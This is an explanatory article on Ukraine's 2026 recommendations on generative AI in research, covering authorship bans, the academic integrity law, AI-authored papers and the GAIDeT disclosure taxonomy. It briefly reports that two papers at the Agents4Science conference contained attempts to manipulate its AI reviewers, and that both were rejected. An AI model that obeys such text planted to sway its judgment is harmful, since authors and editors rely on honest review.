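# Ukraine's 2026 recommendations on generative AI in science

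## What Ukraine's ministry published

On 22 October 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Мінцифра, or Mintsyfra) published recommendations on using generative AI in science. They are for researchers, manuscript reviewers, journals and scientific institutions.

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code, images or data in response to instructions. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), the nearest EU counterpart to the Ukrainian text, use almost the same definition. In peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript or proposal before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. Fabrication means inventing data, results or sources and presenting them as real. Generative AI affects both because a chatbot can produce a passable referee's report or a passable table of invented measurements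 in a few seconds.

### Authors and funding

The ministry (Мінцифра) announced the recommendations in *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором* ("Artificial intelligence will never become a co-author"), a two-minute article from its press office that links to the full document. The account of the rules below relies on that article, so it follows the press office's wording and may leave out definitions or exceptions.

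The ministry wrote the recommendations with an expert group, whose members the press office did not name. A project called "Digitalisation for Growth, Integrity and Transparency" (UK DIGIT) supported the work. The Eurasia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs UK DIGIT, and UK International Development, the British government's aid programme, pays for it.

UK DIGIT had also supported the Ministry of Digital Transformation's 2025 guidance on AI for universities, *Рекомендації щодо відповідального впровадження та використання технологій штучного інтелекту*. There the ministry took sole responsibility for the content and added that the views expressed did not necessarily reflect British government policy. It also listed its collaborators, the Ministry of Education and Science and a working group of fifteen people. The 2026 announcement has no such list and does not mention the education ministry,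 which oversees Ukraine's universities. It is unclear from the announcement whether working editors, referees or grant officers contributed to rules that concern their own jobs.

### What each group receives

The recommendations give researchers rules for delegating tasks to AI. Researchers must keep human control over the work and disclose their use of AI through the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), a list of research tasks that authors use to show which ones they delegated.

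Reviewers get instructions on keeping manuscripts confidential, together with a ban on handing the expert assessment to a neural network.

Мінцифра expects journals and institutions to draw on the document when they write their own internal policies, protect personal data and decide how far to rely on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The document addresses researchers and reviewers directly, as people with duties.

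### Forbidden and permitted uses

The ministry describes its bans as a clear list of unacceptable practices. Researchers may not:

- name an algorithm as an author of a scientific work;
- use AI to fabricate information;
- involve AI in decisions about qualifications or funding.

The ministry also says that editors and institutions cannot reject a work solely because of an AI detector's score. The ban on AI assessment in peer review belongs with these rules, although the press office lists it among the instructions for reviewers.

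Against the bans the ministry sets a group of "safe scenarios", in which AI may:

- check spelling and do basic formatting;
- edit and translate a text that the author has already written;
- find keywords and organise metadata, the descriptive details that let databases index a paper;
- prepare program code and structure the researcher's own ideas.

The list covers editing only for text that already exists, and structuring only for the researcher's own ideas. A chemist who drafts a paper in Ukrainian and has a chatbot translate it into English is clearly within the list. Giving a chatbot a table of results and asking for a discussion section is probably outside it, because the reasoning would come from the software.

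The ministry counts code as safe, perhaps because a researcher can run a program and test it. Code differs from the other items in that no earlier version has to exist. A script that cleans data or fits a model also contains scientific choices, such as which outliers to drop and which test to run, and these can change a result as much as any sentence in the paper.

Neither list mentions searching the literature, summarising other people's papers, analysing data, drawing figures or proposing hypotheses, all of which are ordinary practice. Omitting data analysis is strange, because the press office opens its article by praising neural networks for analysing gigabytes of data. A cautious university could treat the list of safe scenarios as complete and prohibit everything else.

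The safe scenarios are probably examples rather than a complete list. Researchers must report delegated work using a whole taxonomy of research tasks, which makes most sense if they may delegate a fair range of them. The ministry also rejected closed lists in its 2025 guidance for universities, arguing that generative AI is a universal tool, so it makes no sense to list every permitted or prohibited task, and that institutions should describe the rules of use in policies instead. On that approach, an unlisted use is acceptable as long as the researcher stays in control, discloses it and breaks none of the bans. The ministry does not state this in its announcement, so an institution that adopts the lists would do well to state it.

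### The principle behind the lists

The ministry's central principle is that AI is only an auxiliary tool, and that a person is always responsible for the fact-checking, the conclusions and the final result.

The rule about responsibility applies regardless of what the software can do, but the description of AI as an auxiliary tool is more likely to become outdated. The ministry had already addressed AI agents six months earlier in *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents") (Мінцифра, 2026), guidance for the public and private sectors that includes a matrix of levels of autonomy. An agent carries out a task of many steps with limited supervision. The word "auxiliary" poorly describes an agent that searches the literature, writes and runs the analysis code, and drafts the paper.

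A researcher who signs a paper can answer for it however much of the work the software did, but doing so gets harder as the software does more. Someone who receives a finished analysis has to look for weak points they would already know about if they had made every choice themselves. The ministry makes the researcher responsible for checking the work in either case, but does not specify in its summary how much checking is enough.

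### Legal status

The ministry calls the document "recommendations" and, elsewhere in the announcement, a "handbook" (посібник), which it invites the academic community to read. Other wording in the same short announcement is much stricter. According to the headline, the ministry is setting clear limits. Specialists are "obliged" to keep human control and to disclose, and the practices on the list of bans are "categorically forbidden" for researchers.

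The announcement gives no order number, effective date or consequence for violations, all of which a binding order would normally have. The ministry also doesn't name a body that would hear complaints.

The next day, the law newspaper Закон і Бізнес covered the announcement. *Мінцифри визначило, як науковцям можна й не можна використовувати ШІ* (2026) keeps a heading for what is forbidden and lists authorship, fabrication and decisions under it. For peer review, it uses a weaker verb than the ministry did, saying that reviewers are "recommended" to keep manuscripts confidential and not to entrust expert assessment to neural networks. The article cites the ministry's announcement as its source, so the softer verb is most likely the journalists' reading of that announcement and is weak evidence about the wording of the full document. It does suggest how readers with legal training may interpret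 a ministry text called "recommendations".

The ministry's 2025 guidance included an explicit disclaimer that its advice served only to familiarise readers with modern AI. The 2026 text is also best understood as advice, although it is phrased as commands. The ministry has told scientists what it considers unacceptable, but another body has to make that enforceable.

The binding source is the Law on Academic Integrity, which parliament adopted on 18 December 2025 and has been in force since 31 July 2026. It covers everyone in education and research, from school pupils to scientists and administrators. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), which worked on the bill, reported in *The Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine adopted the Law of Ukraine* (2025) that every educational and scientific institution must create an academic integrity system, with policies, procedures and mechanisms for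 preventing and responding to violations. The agency presented this as a way to build a culture of respect for knowledge and authorship, and denied that the approach was punitive. Коваленко (2026), in *Уряд удосконалив процедури, що стосуються академічної доброчесності*, reported that the Cabinet passed a resolution on 17 September 2026 to bring three earlier ones into line with the law. Those resolutions cover academic titles, the training of doctoral candidates and the degree of Doctor of Sciences.

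The Law requires each institution to adopt an internal act with rules on academic integrity, which can make the recommendations binding on its staff. A university can do this for the ban on AI authors by including it in the act, and a journal can do much the same for authors through its submission conditions. Until then, a researcher who ignores the recommendations has only gone against the ministry's advice, unless the Law itself covers the conduct.

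Legislators were already considering such conduct while the Law was a bill, before the ministry wrote its recommendations. *Штучний інтелект у науковій діяльності* ("Artificial intelligence in scientific activity"), a university library's slides on the draft, sets out the relevant clauses. An author could include generated passages if the work declared them and identified the program or method. Publishing generated text or results as one's own without that declaration counted as academic plagiarism. Parliament could still amend these clauses before the final vote, so they are evidence of what the drafters intended but not of what the statute says. Where the statute requires disclosure, researchers must disclose however the ministry words its advice.

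The ministry published the recommendations twelve weeks after the Law took effect. The timing probably helps the ministry, because institutions had a new reason to review their integrity rules and could use a ready-made text on AI. The ministry's announcement does not mention the Law.

### Earlier guidance and what is new

The recommendations are part of a series. By April 2025 the ministry could already refer universities to its recommendations on AI and intellectual property and its advice for civil servants. Мінцифра's *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025), published that June, is for people who build AI systems and has chapters on data, model training, human rights and copyright. Мінцифра has also revised its glossary of AI terms with its expert advisory committee, to give engineers and lawyers a common vocabulary.

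The guidance for universities, *Recommendations for the responsible implementation and use of artificial intelligence technologies* (Артюхов, Демчук and colleagues, 2025), is the document most similar to the 2026 text. According to its abstract for a Ukrainian academic library, it is intended for educators, students, university administrations and researchers. It has more than fifty pages, and much of that is practical help: a procedure for assessing risk before choosing a system, a checklist, sample prompts for tests and oral exams, and a model policy with a scale of acceptable use. The chapter on research takes up three pages.

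Its tone is warmer than that of the 2026 announcement. Мінцифра called a ban on generative AI short-sighted and harmful, and compared it to banning calculators or computers in their day. The comparison is only partly apt, because users don't need to check whether a calculator has invented a number. In its next paragraph, the ministry itself describes hallucination as peculiar to generative AI, and its glossary defines the term as output with inaccurate or false information that misleadingly looks reliable. The ministry therefore named the ability to recognise, reduce or remove hallucinations as the most important skill in working with the software.

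In 2025 the ministry was optimistic about AI and academic integrity. It listed the belief that AI leads to violations among its "myths", saying that correct use and attribution can prevent them. It also described AI as a potentially powerful way to detect violations. In 2026 the ministry is more cautious about detection, at least when software judges the text, and does not let a detector's score alone decide a rejection. The two positions are compatible, but an editor who had read only the 2025 one might have trusted a detector more than the ministry now allows.

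The 2025 and 2026 documents differ more sharply on AI's role in decisions. In 2025 the ministry accepted automated grading as long as teachers could review and approve the results. In 2026 it forbade involving AI in decisions on qualifications or funding, and the announcement makes no exception for cases where a person approves the outcome. The later rule does not necessarily cancel the earlier one, because grading a student's essay is different from awarding a degree. A university that uses both documents will have to decide which assessments count as coursework and which as decisions on qualifications.

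Unlike the ministry's 2025 guidance, the 2026 recommendations deal only with science, give direct instructions to reviewers and journals, and ban three named practices outright. The bans still fit the 2025 guidance, in which the ministry wanted every policy on generative AI to define clearly what does and does not violate academic integrity. Bans on named practices do this more usefully than a general appeal to responsible use.

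In 2025 the ministry also warned that rules on AI were at an early stage and needed constant revision, and it told readers to check that they had the current version. The 2026 announcement does not include a review date.

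## Why AI may not be listed as an author

The ministry's headline was about the ban on naming an algorithm as an author. The ban is based on Article 1 of Ukraine's Law on Academic Integrity, which defines an author as a natural person whose own labour created an academic work or part of one. A natural person is a human being, as distinct from a company or another body with legal personality, so the definition excludes both ChatGPT and its developer, OpenAI.

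Article 2 leaves copyright to other legislation, so the definition determines who may be listed as an author of a paper, not who owns the text.

Article 8 requires a published work to name all its authors. The work must also name other contributors, such as people who advised, edited, translated or ran experiments, and state what each of them did. Article 8 keeps the draft's requirement to declare AI-generated material and identify the program or method used. A translation program does not count as a contributor, even when it does the same job as a human translator.

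The Law has no specific penalty for a researcher who lists a chatbot as an author anyway. Article 25, on attributing authorship, covers naming a person who took no part in creating the work, but a chatbot is not a person and may have written most of the text. Article 29 covers publishing AI output as one's own without declaring it, but naming ChatGPT in the byline discloses its use. A journal can refuse the paper or correct the byline, which is probably enough. A university probably could not also punish the author for an integrity violation, because under Article 18 only a statute can add new kinds of violation.

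### The accountability argument

Journal editors arrived at the same rule by asking what an author has to do. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals outside medicine also follow, requires every author to meet four conditions. An author must have:

- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data;
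- drafted the text or revised it critically;
- approved the version to be published;
- agreed to answer for the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A language model can plausibly meet the first two conditions. The case against AI authors depends on the other two.

Somebody has to take responsibility for a published paper because other people rely on it, sometimes when treating patients or spending public money. Before publication, that person must approve the final version and declare any conflict of interest, such as shares in the company whose drug is on trial. Afterwards, they must reply to readers who find a problem, and correct or retract the paper if the readers are right. These acts matter because the person performing them can be held accountable. A researcher who approves a paper with invented data can lose their reputation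 or job. Under the Law, sanctions for researchers include exclusion from grant competitions for one to three years, loss of a degree and dismissal, none of which can be applied to a program.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, said in February 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a submitted work. It also said that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences because they lack legal standing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added its own statement against listing chatbots as authors that May.

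An AI agent can now answer a reader's email, rerun the analysis and draft a correction, so part of this reasoning, that software cannot respond to an inquiry, is out of date, though it was reasonable in 2023. An agent can also approve the final version in writing if asked, but that approval binds nobody, and better software will not change this. Supporters of the rule would do better to argue that AI faces no consequences for a paper than that it cannot do these tasks.

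The argument also has a limit. It establishes that a person must answer for the paper, and leaves open who did the work.

### ChatGPT on the byline in 2023

The rule is a reaction to researchers listing AI as an author. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, the journal *Nature* reported that at least four papers and preprints had credited the chatbot as an author. One was a preprint about ChatGPT's performance on the American medical licensing exam. Another was an editorial in a nursing education journal. The journal's editor-in-chief said the credit had been included by mistake, and the journal later removed it.

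Publishers responded within days. *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authorship carries accountability, and asked researchers to document their use of such tools. *Science* also banned AI-generated text. It relaxed that ban in November 2023 but kept its ban on AI authors. Mintsyfra's 2026 rule therefore brings Ukraine in line with what large journals have required for more than three years.

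### The conference that required AI authors

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI tried the opposite rule in 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes their conference, where every paper had to list an AI as first author, the place that in many fields goes to whoever did most of the work. The AI had to contribute substantially to planning, carrying out and writing the research, and people could be co-authors. The organisers chose this rule because, they said, AI's real role in research is hard to study when journals prohibit AI co-authors and researchers often hide how they use AI. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted a paper to the conference, describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship.

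The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored the other 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers. All 48 had a model as first author, and 27% credited more than one model.

Bianchi and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the human and AI shares of the work at four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers, which the organisers read as a sign that better work involved more human input. The evidence for that is thin because the shares are self-reported and the numbers are small. About seven accepted papers were in this group, compared with the eleven expected from its share of submissions.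 Papers where AI did most of the work at every stage, a looser measure, made up almost equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

The AI reviewers' average scores differed widely. GPT-5 gave 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", though the paper's human reviewer suspected that the results were incomplete or cherry-picked.

The findings on errors matter more for authorship. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in more than half of the submissions. The organisers also found that two papers contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither. An AI first author cannot answer for either problem, so Bianchi and colleagues concluded that human co-authors must check the references carefully. To vouch for their own paper about the conference, the organisers listed five people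 as authors, who all approved the final manuscript and declared no competing interests.

The conference produced a detailed public record of who had done what, which ordinary papers rarely contain. Мінцифра made no exception for such experiments in its announcement, so a Ukrainian researcher who submitted to Agents4Science would break the ban by following the conference's rules. An institution could reasonably allow these submissions in its internal act.

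### Proofs that no human had understood

A harder case is OpenAI's publication of 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 6 October 2026, sixteen days before the ministry's announcement. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning roughly that nobody expects an efficient method to exist.

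People did a small share of this work, choosing about 4,000 problems and deciding what to publish. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI stated that a single AI agent had generated almost all the results from a single prompt.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the first reactions a day later. The Unique Games proof had a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, but Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that humans appeared to have understood hardly any of the 372 proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked for years towards a proof of Unique Games, found that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found many of the citations irrelevant or confusing, and thought the paper impossible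 to read without help from AI.

OpenAI announced the release in its own name in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which credits the results to an unnamed "internal frontier model". The company put the papers in its own online repository, with protocols for revising and citing them. It has had to use these protocols. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones by 10 October. OpenAI thus openly credited the AI with the discoveries but handled the corrections itself.

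Ukrainian law does not provide for this arrangement. Neither the model nor the company can be an author under Article 1, because neither is a natural person. An employee who typed the prompt is a natural person, but it would be a stretch to claim that the employee's own labour created the proof. A paper of this kind may therefore have no author under the Law, although Article 8 requires a published work to name all its authors. Nobody meets all four of the ICMJE's conditions either, because the model made the contribution and only people can accept accountability.

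Mathematicians had anticipated the problem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, lists among the discipline's values that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. In September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), made up of nine prominent mathematicians, proposed what to do when that is impossible. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but it is independent of the company and its members take no payment.

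AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, starts from the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-assisted paper should submit it to a journal and give talks on it as usual. A paper that nobody yet understands should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of later changes. The AI company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also help pay for the work of understanding the result.

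OpenAI partly followed this. It used its own repository while it looked for alternatives, and Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries for only ten of the proofs.

AGMAI's proposal handles the authorless paper better than the Law or the ICMJE. It lets a valuable result appear without anyone having to pretend to be its author, and it reserves journals for work that a person can explain. Ukraine could adopt the same division without changing its definition of an author.

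### The case for naming the AI

The best argument against the ban is that it can make bylines misleading. Readers take the names on a paper to show who did the work. If a model found the central idea and wrote most of the text, the ban still requires a byline that names only the human.

Signing a model's work as one's own harms other researchers, though not the model, which has no career. Appointment panels and funders judge people by their papers, so someone who signs a model's work gains an advantage over a colleague who spent two years on a proof. Mathematicians care a great deal about who gets credit. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result on unique games in September 2026, amid rumours of OpenAI's proof.

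The ban can also turn responsibility into a formality. A person who cannot follow a proof can still sign it, and readers then take the signature as evidence of a check that never took place. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) similarly argued in *AI and Mathematical Research* that AI can allow people to publish correct results under their own names without understanding them. They concluded that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship or to judge someone's competence.

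Large human collaborations have a similar weakness, because a physicist on a paper with hundreds of authors cannot check everything in it. The ICMJE therefore expects each author to know which colleague is responsible for which part, so that every part can be traced to a person who made or supervised it. If a model made the part, it may be traceable only to someone who received the output.

Adding the model's name to the byline would make the record of who did the work more accurate, but it would not mean the paper was checked better or that anyone else was accountable for it. It could even make things worse if the human authors did not take responsibility for the section the model wrote.

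A better reply to the charge of false bylines is to record credit and responsibility separately. The byline would name the people who answer for the paper, and another part of the paper would state who or what did each task. Film credits have long worked roughly this way, and Article 8 of the Law already contains the beginnings of such a system. The ministry's requirement to report delegated tasks under GAIDeT could supply the detail. Bianchi and colleagues recommended that journals adopt a checklist of human and AI contributions at every stage, which would work just as well with only people on the byline.

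*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), for example, describes an AI system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training method. The researchers checked and edited the output and submitted the paper to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it for a main talk after peer review. They presented the system as a tool and kept responsibility for the methods, claims, authorship and disclosure.

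Separate records do not prevent a person from signing a paper they do not understand. To prevent that, a journal has to require more of those who sign, for example that at least one author can explain the main argument to a referee. In mathematics, Lean certificates partly remove the need for such understanding, because someone can vouch for a proof's correctness after checking only that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. But Leech and colleagues counted complete certificates for only 42% of OpenAI's results, and a study of soil bacteria or voting behaviour cannot have one, so in most of science a person still has to understand the work to answer for it.

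The ban is therefore still justified despite the objection, provided that authors disclose their use of AI in enough detail to supply what the byline leaves out. If they disclose only that they "used AI", the critics are right that the byline is misleading.

### What "auxiliary tool" can describe

The ministry bases the rule on the principle that AI is only an auxiliary tool, a phrase already in use in Ukraine. НРАТ (2026), the portal of the National Repository of Academic Texts, wrote in February that generative AI is not and should not be an autonomous participant in research. Charles University in Prague had earlier given a fuller version of the idea in its *Recommendations Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which allow that AI may make discoveries researchers have missed but compare its role in interpretation to that of applied statistics or data visualisation.

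The comparison holds for much current practice. A researcher who fits a regression has chosen the method and can explain how it turns data into an estimate. Aaronson's use of GPT-5 on a proof in 2025 was similar. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson recalled telling the model why its first attempt was wrong and getting a better one, "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague". A colleague is more than a tool, but Aaronson knew what the proof needed and judged every attempt. At the time, Aaronson thought AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

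Thirteen months later, the Unique Games proof no longer fitted the comparison with a statistical method. Such a method does not choose its own approach to a problem, whereas the model invented a code that specialists had not thought of. Many cases fall in between. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that some results came out of long conversations between mathematicians and chatbots, while in others algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. "Auxiliary" accurately describes AI's role in the conversations, but it is plainly wrong for the largely automated results.

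The principle still holds as a rule about who is responsible for a paper. But a researcher may misread it as a description of how the work was done, and conclude that a tool cannot have had the main idea, so there is nothing important to disclose.

The wording of the Law could lead researchers to think they need not disclose an idea that came from AI. Article 8 requires credit for another person's ideas as well as their texts and images, but for AI it refers only to a generated "object". A mathematician who gets the key idea from a chatbot and writes the whole proof in their own words may conclude that the paper contains no such object. Article 29 is broader. It covers texts, images, models, data and "other results", and an idea for a proof is arguably a result. A university or journal can remove the doubt by adding a rule that authors must say when the central idea came from AI.

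## How researchers must disclose AI use

Article 8(4) of Ukraine's Law on Academic Integrity requires authors who use an AI-generated object in an academic work to report this in the work itself and give the method of generation, a reference to the program or its description, or both. The rule covers journal articles, dissertations, monographs, textbooks and students' theses. The ministry recommends a more detailed way of disclosing AI-generated material.

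Under Article 8(4), whoever sets the requirements for the work, usually a journal or university, decides the format of the disclosure. The article does not require authors to say what task the software did or how they checked the result, so a footnote naming ChatGPT could be enough. The Ministry of Digital Transformation asks for more, because authors who disclose under GAIDeT have to list the tasks. A journal can combine the two duties by requiring a GAIDeT statement, which also names the program.

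GAIDeT also covers AI help that leaves no generated object in the paper, such as an idea for a proof, which an author would declare as conceptualisation. Article 8(4) may not cover such help, but Article 6 requires researchers to give truthful information about their methods and equipment. That plausibly includes using a model to sort interview transcripts, even if none of its output appears in the paper.

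### What GAIDeT lists

GAIDeT came out of the dispute over AI authorship. Serhii Nazarovets and Jaime Teixeira da Silva had studied papers that credited ChatGPT as an author. Yana Suchikova and Natalia Tsybuliak replied in the same journal that ChatGPT was not an author but that science needed a taxonomy of its contributions. In the interview *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), Suchikova, a materials scientist and vice-rector of Berdyansk State Pedagogical University, described how the four then began working together.

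*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) was meant to fill a gap left by two existing schemes. CRediT, which many journals use, has 14 roles for human contributors, such as data curation, but none for AI. A taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, covers AI use but does not divide it by stage of research. The four authors drew on existing taxonomies and the literature, and agreed on the categories through repeated rounds of consensus-building. They left empirical validation to future work.

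The taxonomy divides research into stages (the macro level) and tasks within each stage (the micro level). *Why universities must lead on honest AI disclosure*, the four authors' 2025 article in Times Higher Education, gives examples of both. ScienceRise: Medical Science, a journal that has adopted a version of GAIDeT, publishes a longer list of tasks for its authors. The table combines the examples from both sources under the eight stages in GAIDeT's online form and adds two examples for conceptualisation from the four authors' other writing.

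| Stage | Tasks a researcher might delegate |
|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Generating ideas; preliminary testing of hypotheses |
| Literature review | Searching for and organising sources; synthesis; assessing novelty and finding gaps; analysing market trends or patents |
| Methodology | Designing the study; developing protocols; selecting methods |
| Software development and automation | Generating or optimising code; automating processes; creating algorithms for data analysis |
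| Data management | Collecting, validating, cleaning and organising data; analysis; visualisation; checking reproducibility |
| Writing and editing | Generating text; proofreading and editing; translation; formulating conclusions; preparing press releases |
| Ethics review | Analysing bias and ethical risks; monitoring ethics and confidentiality |
| Supervision | Assessing quality; identifying trends and limitations; making recommendations; supporting publication |

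The list records which tasks were delegated to AI, but a task's inclusion does not mean that delegating it is approved. For example, the list includes formulating conclusions, for which the ministry always holds a person responsible. An author who ticks that task has been honest, but an editor may still decide that the author relied too much on AI.

Journals that require GAIDeT can still ask for different things. ScienceRise: Medical Science presents its list of GAIDeT tasks as the only ones authors may delegate to AI, and leaves out conceptualisation, text generation and translation. An author who translated a paper with AI, which the ministry considers safe, would have no item to choose. The journal also asks for the surname of the author who oversaw the AI, which GAIDeT's own form makes optional by allowing authors to share responsibility.

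The taxonomy specifies how much human oversight each kind of delegation needs, but the standard declaration describes every task as done under full human oversight. It also makes the authors entirely responsible for the manuscript and repeats that AI tools are not authors. Suchikova had objected to an early version of the Law that said a person could not be the author of a work that a program generated automatically at that person's request. She argued that a human must remain accountable even when AI helped. The adopted Law's definition of an author does not contain that exclusion.

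Three of GAIDeT's four authors work at Ukrainian universities. It is not known whether any of them served in the ministry's unnamed expert group and helped recommend their own taxonomy. They would not have earned money from the recommendation, because the online form is free and anyone may adapt it. But they ask users to cite their paper, and a national recommendation could bring many citations.

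### The declaration generator

The four authors built a free web page that turns a researcher's answers into a statement. The *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, which is still a beta version, has English and Ukrainian editions and five fields:

1. "Who delegated the tasks?" The researcher enters the name of the responsible author, or "Collective responsibility" if all the authors share it.
2. "Which LLM (and version) was used?" An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researcher names the product and version, such as ChatGPT-5, because "ChatGPT" alone could mean any of several models.
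3. "Select Delegated Tasks". The researcher ticks tasks under the eight stages.
4. "Additional Comments". This optional field is for short clarifications, for example that the AI translated only some passages.
5. "Generated Declaration". The page produces the text, and the researcher copies it into the manuscript.

The form has no field for which section of the paper the AI affected or how anyone checked its output, though researchers can add this in the comments. They also cannot select a level of oversight. CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, an adaptation for the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, includes the statement that all the selected tasks "were performed under full human supervision". A researcher who ran generated code without reading it gets the same sentence as one who tested every line, unless they edit the declaration.

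The recommended place for the disclosure is a separate section directly after the CRediT roles, so that readers can see the human and AI contributions together. The instructions for the GAIDeT Declaration Generator (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) also allow it in the methods or acknowledgements. *Інструкція щодо використання GAIDeT Declaration Generator в освітньому процесі*, a Ukrainian guide to using the generator in education, places students' declarations before the reference list in written work and on the last slide or in the notes of a presentation.

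GAIDeT's terms also have permanent machine-readable codes, listed in Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy*. If journals stored these codes with their articles, anyone could count how many papers declared AI translation without searching the text for every possible wording.

### A worked example

Suppose that Olena Marchenko, an imaginary ecologist, surveyed insects in 40 meadows. She wrote her paper in Ukrainian, used ChatGPT to translate it into English, and had it write the code for her statistical analysis. Her statement could read:

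> **Use of generative AI.** The author delegated two tasks from the GAIDeT taxonomy (2025) to ChatGPT-5 in September 2026: code generation and translation. ChatGPT wrote the R script that removes incomplete records and fits the regression model in the Results. The author chose the model and the rule for incomplete records, read the whole script and tested it on simulated data with a known answer. ChatGPT received the column names but no survey data. The script is in the supplementary files. The author wrote the manuscript in Ukrainian, ChatGPT translated it into English, and the author compared the two versions sentence by sentence and corrected the translation. ChatGPT is not an author of this paper. Olena Marchenko supervised both tasks and is responsible for the code, the translation and the conclusions.

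The generator would supply roughly the first and last paragraphs. Marchenko would write the middle two herself, in the comments field or in the manuscript. The first paragraph probably satisfies Article 8(4) because it reports the use and names the program. The middle paragraphs are more useful to a referee, who can look at the exclusion rule and the script instead of guessing what "code generation" covered.

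She has to choose the tasks carefully. Marchenko ticked code generation because she selected the statistical model and ran the script herself. If she had uploaded her data and asked ChatGPT to find a pattern, she should have ticked data analysis too. If ChatGPT had recommended the regression, she should also have ticked selecting methods. The script might be identical in all three cases, but in the last two she would have left more of the scientific decisions to ChatGPT.

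### How many authors disclose

Few published papers disclose AI use. He and Bu's *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) reports the largest gap between rules and practice. It compared journals' AI policies with explicit declarations and with signs of AI use in papers, including words such as "foster" and "groundwork", which earlier research had linked to AI-assisted writing. Counting these words can show that AI use is spreading across thousands of papers, but not that a particular author used it.

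*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that about 70% of the journals had an AI policy, but only about 0.1% of the full-text papers examined from 2023 onwards explicitly disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate rose from roughly 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, while the statistical signs pointed to much wider use.

These percentages are shares of all papers, including those written without AI, so they understate how often AI users disclose. Even if only one paper in ten had used AI in early 2025, a rate of 0.43% would mean that only about one user in 23 declared it. Some of the others may have broken no rule, because their journals did not require disclosure or exempted language editing. He and Bu also could not show that policies caused the rise in disclosure, and their figures stop well before Ukraine's Law took effect.

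Journals' disclosure rules differ widely. Among He and Bu's examples, the *Journal of World Prehistory* requires authors to say which AI tool they used and how, while the *Annals of Mathematics* does not consider papers generated with AI products. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* asks for no disclosure because its editors cannot screen for AI use consistently. A disclosure rule that editors can't check mainly affects authors who would have been honest without it.

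Researchers' own explanations suggest that some fail to disclose AI use out of confusion or habit, not only to conceal it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, who found that researchers probably didn't disclose AI use because they had decided for themselves that it was appropriate or thought AI had become too normal to mention. In slides for a Ukrainian summer school in July 2025, Suchikova reported a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 63% of researchers named unclear guidance on acceptable use as the main obstacle to using AI.

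A standard list of tasks could help researchers who don't know what to report, but it will do less for those who see no reason to report anything. Ukraine has an advantage over a journal acting alone in dealing with the second group, because undeclared generated material can also be an integrity violation under the Law.

Suchikova has proposed a test of success for journals that adopt GAIDeT. After one year, at least 80% of submissions should contain a valid declaration, and editors should send fewer queries about what the AI did. Three Ukrainian journals, including the *Kharkiv Dental Journal*, had started pilots by September 2025. The 80% target makes most sense if authors who used no AI also have to say so. That rule would be useful even without the target, because a missing statement can currently mean either that the author used no AI or that the author used it and did not disclose it.

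### Whether disclosure lowers trust

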